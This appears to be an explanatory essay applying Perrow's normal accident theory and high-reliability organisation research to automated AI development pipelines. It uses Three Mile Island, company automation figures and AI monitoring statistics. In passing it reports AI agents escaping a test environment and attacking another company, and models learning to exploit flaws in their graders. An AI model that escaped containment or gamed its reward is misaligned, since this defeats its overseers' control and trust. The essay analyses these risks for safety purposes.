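# Normal accident theory and automated AI development pipelines

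## What Perrow claimed, and how an automated AI pipeline works

Normal accident theory is an account of why some technologies have serious accidents even when competent people design and run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of nuclear plants, petrochemical works, aircraft, ships, dams and the space programme. He traced the worst accidents in these industries to how a system's parts fit together, and argued that no amount of operator training or safety procedures could eliminate them.

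The companies that build large AI models have begun to hand much of that work to AI systems. Models now write training code, produce training data, score other models' work and monitor those models as they run. Whether Perrow's theory applies here depends on exactly what he claimed and on how much of the work happens without a person between steps.

### Complexity, coupling and the chart

Perrow's theory rests on two properties of a system. The first, interactive complexity, is the degree to which a system's parts can affect each other in ways that are unplanned, unfamiliar or not visible at the time. In a linear system, by contrast, failures spread along the production line in an order everyone knows. When one station on a car assembly line stops, cars pile up behind it and the stations ahead run out of work, and the foreman can see both from the floor. Perrow's definition of interactive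 complexity, quoted in HiddenCove's essay on governing digital systems, *When Accidents Are Normal*, covers any component that can act on others "outside the normal production sequence", whether or not the designers meant it to. For example, if a heat exchanger that cools one tank and warms another fails, the temperature goes wrong in both tanks at once, and an operator who watches only one of them will look for the cause in the wrong place.

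Tight coupling is a lack of slack, the spare time, capacity or alternatives that let people absorb a fault in one part before it spreads to the next. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary from the patient-safety service of the US health department, stresses that a tightly coupled process, once started, must finish within a certain period. Many health-care organisations are complex, but by that standard only hospitals are tightly coupled. A surgeon cannot put off the rest of an operation until Monday in the way that a clinic can rebook a patient.

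Perrow treated the two properties as independent and drew them as the axes of a chart.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

Engineers understand well how water passes through a dam, but once the wall starts to fail, they can't stop the water while they decide what to do. In a university, teaching, funding and research affect each other in unexpected ways, but a cancelled lecture can wait a week. An assembly line is easy to understand, and a manager can stop it and let the parts pile up. The operators of a nuclear plant have neither a process that is easy to understand nor time to think when something goes wrong, and Perrow expected normal accidents in this quarter of his chart.

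Perrow placed each industry by his own judgement and admitted that he knew of no reliable way to measure complexity or coupling, so the chart cannot settle close cases. He put research and development firms beside universities, among the complex but loosely coupled organisations. An AI laboratory in which people wrote the code, ran an experiment and argued over the result before starting the next one would belong there too. Its place is less clear once agents do most of this work around the clock.

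### System accidents and component failures

Perrow's book opens with an example of someone missing a job interview. The person finds the coffee pot cracked, then locks the keys in the car. A neighbour's car is unavailable because its generator has failed, and a strike has stopped the buses. Each mishap is trivial and each had a backup. Perrow attributes the missed interview to the way these arrangements depended on one another, not to any single mishap.

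He called an event of this kind a system accident, meaning one caused by the unanticipated interaction of several failures. In a component failure accident, the failures are linked in an anticipated sequence. For example, a bearing seizes, the pump stops, the tank behind it runs dry and a boiler overheats. Even if four parts break and the building is destroyed, this is still a component failure accident, because any engineer on the site could have predicted the sequence. Perrow counted designs, procedures, operators, supplies and the surrounding environment as components, along with hardware.

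How an accident is classified depends heavily on what counts as "anticipated". If one engineer foresaw a combination of failures and wrote a memo that nobody on shift read, two honest analysts could classify the accident differently. Hindsight also makes classification harder, because almost any chain of failures looks foreseeable afterward.

A part that works as designed can also contribute to an accident. HiddenCove applies the theory to Aeroflot Flight 593, which crashed in 1994 after a child in the cockpit pressed lightly on the control yoke. The pressure disengaged the autopilot's control of the ailerons, the surfaces that roll an aircraft. The crew were used to more obvious warnings and missed a subtle alert. The autopilot kept controlling the other axes as designed, which hid the slow roll until recovery was impossible.

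Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the make-up of the system, however often they happen. He compared them to death, which is normal for human beings although each person dies only once, and he said that component failure accidents far outnumber system accidents. AHRQ PSNet states the claim in terms of probability, saying that a major accident in a complex, tightly coupled setting becomes more likely over time, whatever steps people take to increase safety. This makes the theory awkward to test, because a few quiet years do not refute it and a defender can attribute a long clean record to temporary luck.

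Perrow also explained why people build complex, tightly coupled systems. Such systems are more efficient because they do without slack, backups and staff who understand the whole plant, all of which cost money. The changes that would make a plant safer therefore also take away part of the reason for having it.

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

Perrow's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor had two water circuits. Water in the primary circuit flowed under high pressure through the core and picked up heat. It passed that heat to the secondary circuit in the steam generators, where the secondary water boiled into steam that drove the turbine.

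The accident began in the secondary circuit at about four in the morning. Workers had spent hours trying to clear a blockage in the polisher, a unit that cleans the secondary water. Moisture apparently got into the compressed-air lines that controlled some of the plant's valves, and valves at the polisher closed. The pumps that fed the steam generators stopped, and the turbine shut down automatically, as designed.

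Emergency pumps started within seconds to replace the lost water, but no water got through because someone had left a valve shut on each of the two pipes, probably during maintenance two days earlier. The control panel had a light for each valve, but a maintenance tag covered one light. The operators had good reason to think the valves were open, and nobody noticed the other light for eight minutes.

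Heat and pressure now rose in the primary circuit. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, and the reactor shut itself down, although its fuel continued to give off heat. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water began to pour out. The valve's panel light went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had shut, but the light showed only whether current was reaching the mechanism that opened it. Everything from the first pump to the stuck valve took about thirteen seconds.

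Two minutes later, high-pressure pumps came on automatically to top up the primary circuit. The operators' readings conflicted. Pressure in the circuit was falling, but the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the circuit's pressure steady. No gauge measured the water over the core, so the operators judged it from the pressuriser level. Their training had warned them above all against letting that tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency water. This would have been a reasonable response to too much water, but the reactor had too little. The level was rising because water in the core had started to boil, and the steam was pushing water up towards the open valve.

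Better clues existed. The tank that caught water from the relief valve overfilled, but its gauges were behind the main panel. The pipe below the valve was hot, but the valves there had leaked before the accident, so the staff were used to the heat. More than a hundred alarms went off, and the printer that logged them fell far behind. Well over two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived for the next shift suspected the relief valve, and the crew closed a backup valve on the same line. About half of the core melted that morning, though engineers established this only years later. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

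Moisture in an air line, two shut valves, a stuck relief valve and a badly wired light would each have been a minor maintenance problem on its own. Perrow's case rests on their combination, and on the fact that the crew had to work it out from misleading instruments. In a 1982 essay, he argued that complex systems inevitably contain several simultaneous faults that planning cannot avoid and operators cannot immediately understand.

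The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputed Perrow's reading of his best example, Three Mile Island. He argued in 2001 that management failures, above all failures to pass on information, explain the accident well enough. The history gives Hopkins some support, because people in the industry had already seen the sequence that Perrow called unanticipated. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators there also cut back the emergency water, but the lesson never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

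### From data to release and back again

An automated AI development pipeline runs from data through training, testing and release to monitoring, and AI systems do much of the work at each stage. The large companies share this outline, but developers differ in the details and publish few of them.

A developer first gathers text, code and images from the web and from licensed collections, then filters them. Programs delete duplicates and junk, and small models score documents for quality or for hazardous content, because people could not read trillions of words. Developers also train on material that models wrote. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said in the filing for its planned share sale that it increasingly uses Claude to generate and process training data, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. People choose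 the sources and the filtering rules, but they can look at only a sample of what comes through.

In pretraining, the model begins as an enormous set of random numbers, called weights, and learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next one and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model they can return to if something goes wrong.

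AI agents, which use tools such as a command line to carry out multi-step tasks, now help tend these runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's account of its own research, lists monitoring runs and technical help among the uses of agents that grew notably between January and August 2026. Attendance has dropped at the office hours some OpenAI teams set up for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, a job that would have taken a person two or three days. Anthropic chose this example, so it may not be typical. People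 still decide how large a run to make and whether to continue it.

Reinforcement learning (RL) turns a pretrained model, which continues text, into one that completes tasks. The model attempts a task many times, such as repairing a faulty program, and an automated grader scores each attempt. Training then makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may run tests on code, compare a mathematical answer with a known one, or, for a research plan, be a second model that applies a written rubric. Each attempt usually runs in a container, a software environment isolated from the rest of the company's machines. People decide, in broad terms, which tasks to include and what the grader should reward. After that, training relies on the scores and nobody reads most of the attempts, and the model can learn to exploit a flaw in the grader as readily as it learns the task.

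Evaluation comes next, although developers also test checkpoints during training. Staff run the model through standard benchmarks and tests for dangerous skills, and they or outside experts try to provoke bad behaviour. Much of this is now automated. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that the Anthropic filing lists automated evaluations and safety audits among the tasks Claude already takes part in. People set the pass marks and judge what a worrying result means.

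Developers usually release a model in steps, from employees to selected customers to the public, which gives them time to find faults while few people depend on it. During the first step, the model can already be working on the company's code, and on the tools for building its successor, before any outsider has used it. Anthropic's chart of code output, for example, marks internal access to its model Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. Code has its own hold point, a place where work stops until a stated check has been passed. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Anthropic estimated that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

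Developers monitor the public's use of released models, and now also monitor their own agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports figures that Anthropic published in September 2026. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A separate system examines transcripts afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review and passes about 50 cases to people.

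Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that one or two transcripts in every thousand are flagged. If each case is a single transcript, people see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, or roughly one in every one to two million transcripts overall. A low blocking rate is good news only if the monitor is reliable, since a monitor that misses problems would produce the same low rate as well-behaved agents.

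The last stage leads back to the first, because records of use, failures that monitors caught, and text and code from the current model can all go into the next model's data or training tasks. Infobae reports that Anthropic, in its filing, calls the process in which each Claude helps build the next "closing the loop" and credits it with advances that let the company train and run models on less computing power. In June, the company was still using the phrase for a future stage in which agents build and train models themselves.

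### How much of the work is automated

Most of the available figures come from the companies themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company counted lines merged to production that its records attribute to Claude. According to the share-sale filing, Claude made more than 90 per cent of code contributions in September 2026.

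These two numbers do not show a reliable trend, because Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90 per cent or more before June, using a looser count that included scripts and experimental code. Infobae points out that the filing does not define a "contribution" or make clear how much of the generated code reaches production without human editing, and that it warns that no third party has independently verified several of the company's operating metrics. The volume of code is also a poor measure of its value. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company said that multiple almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

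Writing code is only part of research. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) describes a broader measure that Anthropic introduced in September. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, labelled "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

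Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent of the work was rated AL3 or above, Mint reports. None of the measured work had reached AL5. Anthropic derived the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. No standard method exists for measuring this, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI systems' work, Business Today notes.

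OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. That share excludes failed tasks, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. High-level planning was a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI says people still decide what to research, which findings to follow up, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

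In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, while the agents designed every experiment. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours. The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

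Outside evidence is more recent and more limited. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR heard that research there advances mainly with AI assistance, and that fully autonomous contributions are small so far but show signs of growing soon. METR estimated that the company was improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take these judgements largely on trust. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown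 Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's judgement that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Although the pipelines are heavily automated, people at both companies still supervise them, choosing the goals and keeping the power to stop the work. Each person is now responsible for more work, and Anthropic reported in June that human review of code had already become a bottleneck.

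## The case that accidents are built into these pipelines

Some writers think that an AI developer could hire careful people, give them good procedures and still have a serious accident, because of how the parts of its pipeline affect one another. They take the general argument from Perrow, who restated it in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, and add claims of their own about AI. At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

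1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect, so any part of a system can fail.
2. In an interactively complex system, two or more small failures will occasionally combine in a way that no designer, procedure or training anticipated. The combination can defeat the safeguards and baffle the operators.
3. In a tightly coupled system, the effects spread before anyone can understand and stop them.
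4. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore have a system accident if people run it for long enough, however well they run it.
5. AI models are opaque, and developers increasingly connect them in pipelines that work faster than people can follow.
6. Competition rewards speed, so developers have little reason to put slack back.

Conclusion: automated AI development pipelines will have serious accidents that good design and good staff cannot rule out.

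*Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, supports the second premise with a simple count. Safety engineers often take one part at a time and ask how it could fail. In a system with 1,000 parts, that means 1,000 cases, but there are also about 500,000 possible pairs of parts and 166 million possible sets of three. Most of these combinations are probably harmless, but nobody can check them all to find the ones that aren't.

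An accident can also happen without any part breaking, as the Aeroflot crash showed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from engineering disasters to AI, makes the same point. For example, a training program is working as designed when it reinforces a model's use of a loophole in its grader.

The argument does not strictly need its last premise, production pressure, because Perrow held that the purest system accidents happen without it, when nobody has done anything seriously wrong. Pressure makes small failures more common, which gives them more chances to combine. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) pairs Perrow's argument with the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's account of drift, in which competing organisations make one small concession after another until they are close to the limit of safe operation. It cites a review of 33 studies that found this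 pattern in all five industries examined, from rail to nuclear power. But managers who notice drift can reverse it, so evidence of drift does not show that an accident was unavoidable.

### How Perrow's theory reached AI

The legal scholar Maas applied normal accident theory to AI early on, in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018). He was writing about deployed AI, in settings such as financial markets and the military, and argued that even narrow systems would be prone to normal accidents. Nobody can formally prove how a neural network will behave or simulate every situation it will encounter. When something goes wrong, operators may not know whether the cause is a sensor, the training data or an attacker. Errors can also spread too fast for a person watching the system to stop them.

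Maas added that a plant's staff can learn from a leaking valve before a serious accident happens, but for some uses of AI nobody knows what a near miss would look like. Even when engineers do notice an anomaly, deadlines discourage them from reporting it, and their company may hide the details to keep rivals from learning how its system works.

Maas also described two situations in which the danger is smaller. Slow human institutions can act as a brake, as when a court has time to question an algorithm's sentencing advice. And in fields such as healthcare, where everyone involved wants safe operation, competitors may still share what they learn. He thought neither protection would survive in a contest such as war, where speed gives an advantage.

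*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) claims that any system will produce normal accidents at a large enough scale, and that adding AI components makes them more likely because operators understand the system less well. This goes further than Perrow, who thought that linear systems mostly have preventable component failures. The paper proposes examining the system around an AI before it fails, instead of looking for a root cause afterwards.

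One example comes from the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which adjusted their own model of the machine they controlled. Such a controller could work well for a long time, start oscillating wildly and then settle down again. While the machine ran steadily, the controller received too little varied information to keep its model accurate, and the resulting drift caused the oscillation. Operators who didn't know about this behaviour couldn't understand what was happening.

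Chan applied the theory to AI in a 2021 workshop paper, *Loss of Control*. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), credited him with the point that a model can do harm when it meets data unlike the data it learned from. They placed the AI of their time in the complex, loosely coupled quarter of Perrow's chart, along with universities, because few systems passed one model's output to another. They placed future AI models in the complex, tightly coupled quarter, with nuclear plants. As evidence of growing complexity, they cited machine translation, which once took several steps with a check at each but was now done by a single neural network without those checks.

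Bianchi and his co-authors also added two dimensions to Perrow's chart. The first, availability, is how easily people can obtain AI models. Many more people can download a model than can build a reactor, so failures can start in many places. The second, incompleteness, means that AI models work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail on unfamiliar inputs, whereas people expect a power plant to work whenever conditions are normal.

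Availability matters less for a pipeline inside one company, but incompleteness strengthens the first premise considerably. Perrow's argument requires only occasional failures, and AI models make errors routinely. If five models work in sequence, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of error, the chain is right only about 77 per cent of the time.

### What has changed since 2023

Bianchi and colleagues could describe the AI systems of their time as highly specialised and unable to take on tasks outside their design. They mentioned, as a special case, systems that used one model's output as a reward for training another. Automated graders have since become routine in reinforcement learning. General-purpose agents also write training code, generate data and monitor other agents, so models now pass work to one another at almost every stage of the pipeline.

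Human review has also moved from before an action to after it. Bianchi and his colleagues considered a self-driving car controlled through a language model, and suggested a confirmation screen so that a person would approve each operation. This would loosen the coupling, because the car would have to wait. On Anthropic's main internal platform, an automated monitor now does that job and people see only a few flagged cases afterwards, so the check no longer gives a person time to think.

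*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a safety analysis of a coding agent inside an AI laboratory, defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, inspect, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a laboratory with an off switch could still lose control if its staff found a problem too late.

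These changes bear out the forecast that developers would connect models more closely, but they do not yet show that the pipeline belongs beside the nuclear plant on Perrow's chart. Two models that exchange work constantly can still be loosely coupled if there is a week's delay between them, or if a saved checkpoint makes any mistake easy to undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns that anyone who applies Perrow to a particular use of AI has to describe the interactions that matter there.

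### Two readings of the summer of 2026

The theory drew new interest after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Silicon Prairies by a writer working on a history of hacking, compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, only wanted to measure the size of the network when he released a program that copied itself between machines. A bug made it spread too fast, and it overwhelmed about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet.

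The essay is more hopeful than Perrow. It argues that people should expect such incidents and even welcome them, because the worm did limited damage and led to the first computer emergency response team. The comparison supports learning from accidents more than it supports the claim that they are unavoidable. Morris's worm spread through a tightly coupled network, but it was one person's faulty program, and a test on a few isolated machines might have exposed the bug.

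Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, comes closer to Perrow's mechanism, although he doesn't mention Perrow. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, was responding to a proposal that companies let AI agents deal with faults first and call a person only when the agents get stuck. He expects this to work in many cases, but he also expects that the agents will eventually face a fault too complicated for them, try to repair it anyway and make it worse. The people called in at that point will have to understand the original fault, the agents' failed repairs and the agents themselves, which may still be making changes.

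Claude's repair of the crashing training jobs at Anthropic went well, but that fault had a single cause, and an engineer had asked for help with it. Hochstein predicts trouble with faults that have several causes, where an agent with permission to act can mistake a symptom for the problem. He also expects more advanced models to behave in more complex ways, which would make their repairs harder for people to follow.

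### Who should decide when something goes wrong

Perrow's doubts about good management come largely from a dilemma over authority. Tight coupling calls for central control, because a disturbance moves quickly and in a fixed order, and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. They have to decide the response, usually in advance, and everyone else has to carry it out at once.

Interactive complexity instead calls for giving operators the freedom to investigate and to depart from the procedure. When small failures combine in a way nobody planned for, the prepared response may be wrong, and only the operators close to the fault can work out what is happening.

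An organisation cannot fully provide both operator discretion and central control. If operators may depart from the procedure, the centre cannot count on an immediate, uniform response. If they must follow it, they will carry it out even when it is wrong, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency water. Williams and Yampolskiy find the same dilemma in the effects of structure, since decentralising loosens the coupling but adds complexity, and centralising does the reverse.

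Perrow found that risky systems were usually too centralised, which designers and managers tend to prefer. He accepted that fast central responses had advantages, and saw no clear solution except a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that shared training and goals can let people act independently and still consistently.

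Suppose a laboratory is running thousands of agents when someone updates a software library used in training, testing and monitoring. Some test scores rise for no good reason, and jobs start to fail. An agent working on one of those jobs can read the logs and might find the cause in minutes. But if this agent is allowed to repair shared software, thousands of others probably are too. One restores the old library, another rewrites its code to suit the new one, and a third keeps restarting the failed jobs. Each repair changes the conditions the other agents are working in, so letting agents make repairs on their own has made the problem more complex.

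The laboratory could instead stop every agent and wait for a central decision. That would limit the damage, but the people in charge would know little except that scores and failure rates had changed. They would also have halted the agents best placed to explain why. Alternatively, they could write rules in advance for an automated monitor to enforce, but those rules would cover only faults that someone had anticipated.

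AI agents might also make the dilemma milder than it was for a control-room crew. Copies of one model can all receive a new instruction at once, and they can read far more logs than people can. A laboratory could let every agent investigate freely but allow only one coordinator to change shared systems. This would combine local knowledge with central control if there were enough time to consult the coordinator. It could still fail if the agents all misread the fault in the same way, which is a real risk when they are copies of one model.

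### Abandon, restrict or tolerate

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow judged which technologies society should accept by how great a catastrophe they could cause and how costly the alternatives would be. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he judged that their risks outweighed any reasonable benefit. He wanted to restrict marine transport and DNA research, which offered large benefits but could be made less risky. He was prepared to tolerate chemical plants, aircraft and air traffic control, which were already self-correcting to some degree and needed only modest improvement.

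In the encyclopedia entry, Perrow reserved the most drastic remedies for systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas. He argued that society should abandon such systems, cut them back sharply, or redesign them to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

Perrow also came to think that catastrophes rarely happen because several conditions have to coincide. The 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. A disaster on that scale needs a large amount of poison, the wrong wind, and people nearby who have no warning. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but the other conditions present at Bhopal were missing each time. Anyone who applies Perrow's policy to AI therefore has to show what a pipeline accident could destroy, as well as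 how likely one is.

Bianchi and colleagues rejected Perrow's first option, saying that AI could not be abandoned because too many economic hopes now depend on it. But the automated pipeline differs from AI as a whole on Perrow's second criterion, because a developer can build models with fewer agents, slower steps and more human review, as all developers did a few years ago. Development would take longer, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Perrow's criteria suggest that the pipeline should be restricted or redesigned rather than abandoned, unless its potential for catastrophe is very high.

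### Can anyone test the theory?

Critics object that no evidence could count against a theory that predicts an accident sooner or later. If the chance of a system accident in any year is *p*, and the years are independent, then the chance of at least one accident in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For any fixed *p* above zero, this chance approaches certainty as *n* grows. Over fifty years, it is about 64 per cent if *p* is one in 50, but half of one per cent if *p* is one in 10,000. Perrow's theory does not give a value for *p*. Williams and Yampolskiy quote Shrivastava and colleagues, who call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes" when the wait may be longer than the life of the system.

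The wait could be shorter for an AI pipeline, because it makes so many decisions in a year. Judging by Anthropic's blocking figures, its monitor checked about a billion decisions in August 2026. At that rate, even very rare combinations of faults could occur, though engineers would also have more small faults to learn from. If they learned quickly enough, *p* would keep falling and the accident might never happen. Perrow said that most industries that started out complex and tightly coupled had found ways to become more linear or more loosely coupled.

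Another difficulty is that writers disagree about which accidents count as system accidents. Perrow judged that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters did not, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes in each. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also reports this judgement. Yet Bianchi and his co-authors say Chernobyl confirms Perrow's theory, and Maas includes Challenger among the accidents it has helped to explain. Perrow's stricter reading is more honest, but it leaves him with Three Mile Island, some close calls at other nuclear plants, and chemical, aircraft and marine accidents that were not catastrophic as examples.

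Perrow's definitions have also drawn criticism. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a close reading of the terms in his book, disputes his statement that complexity and tight coupling will inevitably produce an accident, arguing that those two properties alone do not cause one. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, noted complaints that the theory's terms are imprecise and that it lacks a measure of complexity, a gap Perrow himself had admitted. Sammarco, who worked at the US workplace-safety institute NIOSH, tried to turn the theory into an engineering method for computer-controlled equipment in mines and elsewhere.

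A fair test of the theory would compare many similar systems, including those that have had no accident. Perrow criticised accident investigators for blaming conditions A and B at a wrecked plant without ever visiting the plants that have A and B and are still running. The same criticism applies to his own case studies and to any argument about AI pipelines that starts from the incidents of one summer.

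Frederick Wolf made one of the few attempts at such a comparison. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that researchers had rarely tested the theory since 1984, and sets out a statistical test for these plants. *Normal accident theory validated* (2002) reports on 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. Wolf measured reliability by accidental releases of hazardous substances, and found a statistically significant relationship (*p* = 0.01) between a refinery's reliability and the resources available to it.

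Wolf's study gives Perrow only modest support, despite its title. Wolf counted releases of every kind, including any caused by something as ordinary as a worn seal. A refinery short of money may also neglect maintenance, which would cause more leaks however its parts interacted. The study is therefore evidence about whether some plants are riskier than others, but it cannot show that any of them was bound to have a system accident.

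Wolf also suggested that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the industrial process, whereas Perrow usually treated it as a property of the technology. If Wolf is right, two refineries with the same equipment can have different amounts of slack. Two AI laboratories with the same models could differ in the same way, depending on how many agents each supervisor has to watch and how long each laboratory can delay a release.

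## The reply from high-reliability organizations

If managers partly decide how much slack a plant has, as Wolf suggested, then some of them may be able to run a dangerous system safely for a long time. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, had been studying this possibility since the mid-1980s. They looked for organizations that could have failed disastrously many times and had not. These became known as high-reliability organizations (HROs), which run hazardous, complex operations for long periods with very few serious accidents.

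### What the Berkeley researchers saw

According to *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts's short history of the project, the researchers studied the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant owned by a Californian electric utility. The project began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, where managers from all three felt they faced the same challenges. The researchers then relied mainly on watching people work, because they knew too little at the start to write a useful questionnaire.

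The carriers became the best-known case. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described two ships they had followed from training off California to the South China Sea. Crews launch and land jets on a short, moving runway, surrounded by fuel and live bombs. Many of the sailors are about twenty years old and new to the work. About half the officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months.

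The researchers thought this turnover also helped safety, though it ought to make the ship more dangerous. Because newcomers arrive all the time, nearly everyone aboard is teaching or learning a job. Young officers bring new ideas, and long-serving chief petty officers argue for the old ways. Their arguments keep even standard procedures under scrutiny and stop the crew from settling into a comfortable routine.

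Landings show how the crew catches errors. A hook on the aircraft catches a cable stretched across the deck, and machinery below brakes the cable. Sailors must set that machinery for each aircraft's weight and speed. Too high a setting can pull the hook off, and too low a setting can let the aircraft roll into the sea. Separate teams set the four machines by hand, while up to a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings over the communication lines. Experienced listeners don't follow every word, but they react almost at once to anything unusual.

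In April 1987 the USS Enterprise took its 250,000th landing of this kind. Together, those landings had required about a million individual settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. Veterans estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven errors that serious in twenty years.

The record depended on constant practice. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. They succeeded without an accident, but to the researchers the risk to people and equipment looked noticeably higher.

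### Who decides when the tempo rises

Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at the same time. The carriers switched between the two. Rank and formal orders govern much of the ship's daily life, but events on the flight deck can move too fast for an appeal up the chain of command. Authority then passes to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck has a duty to halt flight operations if they see a serious danger, without asking anyone first. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor for a false alarm.

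La Porte and Paula Consolini described a similar change in air traffic control in 1991. When traffic builds up, other controllers, whatever their rank, gather behind the person handling it and watch for conflicts that he or she might miss. In a recognised emergency, the staff switch again, to a rehearsed response in which everyone has a set task. In what Roberts calls management by exception, managers monitor the decisions of people closer to the work and intervene only when they see that something is about to go wrong.

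This answers a good part of Perrow's dilemma, as long as everyone has had the same long training. But the flight deck's most striking rule gives junior sailors only the power to stop operations. Giving everyone that power is safe if stopping is safe, and a carrier can usually delay its aircraft or send them elsewhere. Stopping was not enough at Three Mile Island, where the reactor had already shut down but its fuel was still producing heat, and the crew needed to find the right repair.

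The switch also depends on someone noticing that the situation is no longer routine. At Three Mile Island, a person arriving for the next shift suspected the relief valve, as the Berkeley group would have hoped. About half of the core melted, but Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* that all of it could have melted without this insight.

### Five principles

Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who had joined the project early on, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld to summarise its findings as five principles. Weick and Sutcliffe's book *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) made these principles popular with managers.

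Preoccupation with failure means treating small errors as warnings and a long run without errors as a reason to look harder. When a seaman on the Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in, the crew sent all airborne planes to land bases until they found the tool. The next day his superiors commended him at a ceremony.

Reluctance to simplify means not settling for the first explanation that seems to fit. To avoid this, HROs move staff between jobs, hire people with unusual training, and hold frequent reviews in which colleagues try to find fault with a decision. These examples come from *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018), a short paper by a computer scientist on what AI developers can learn from HRO research.

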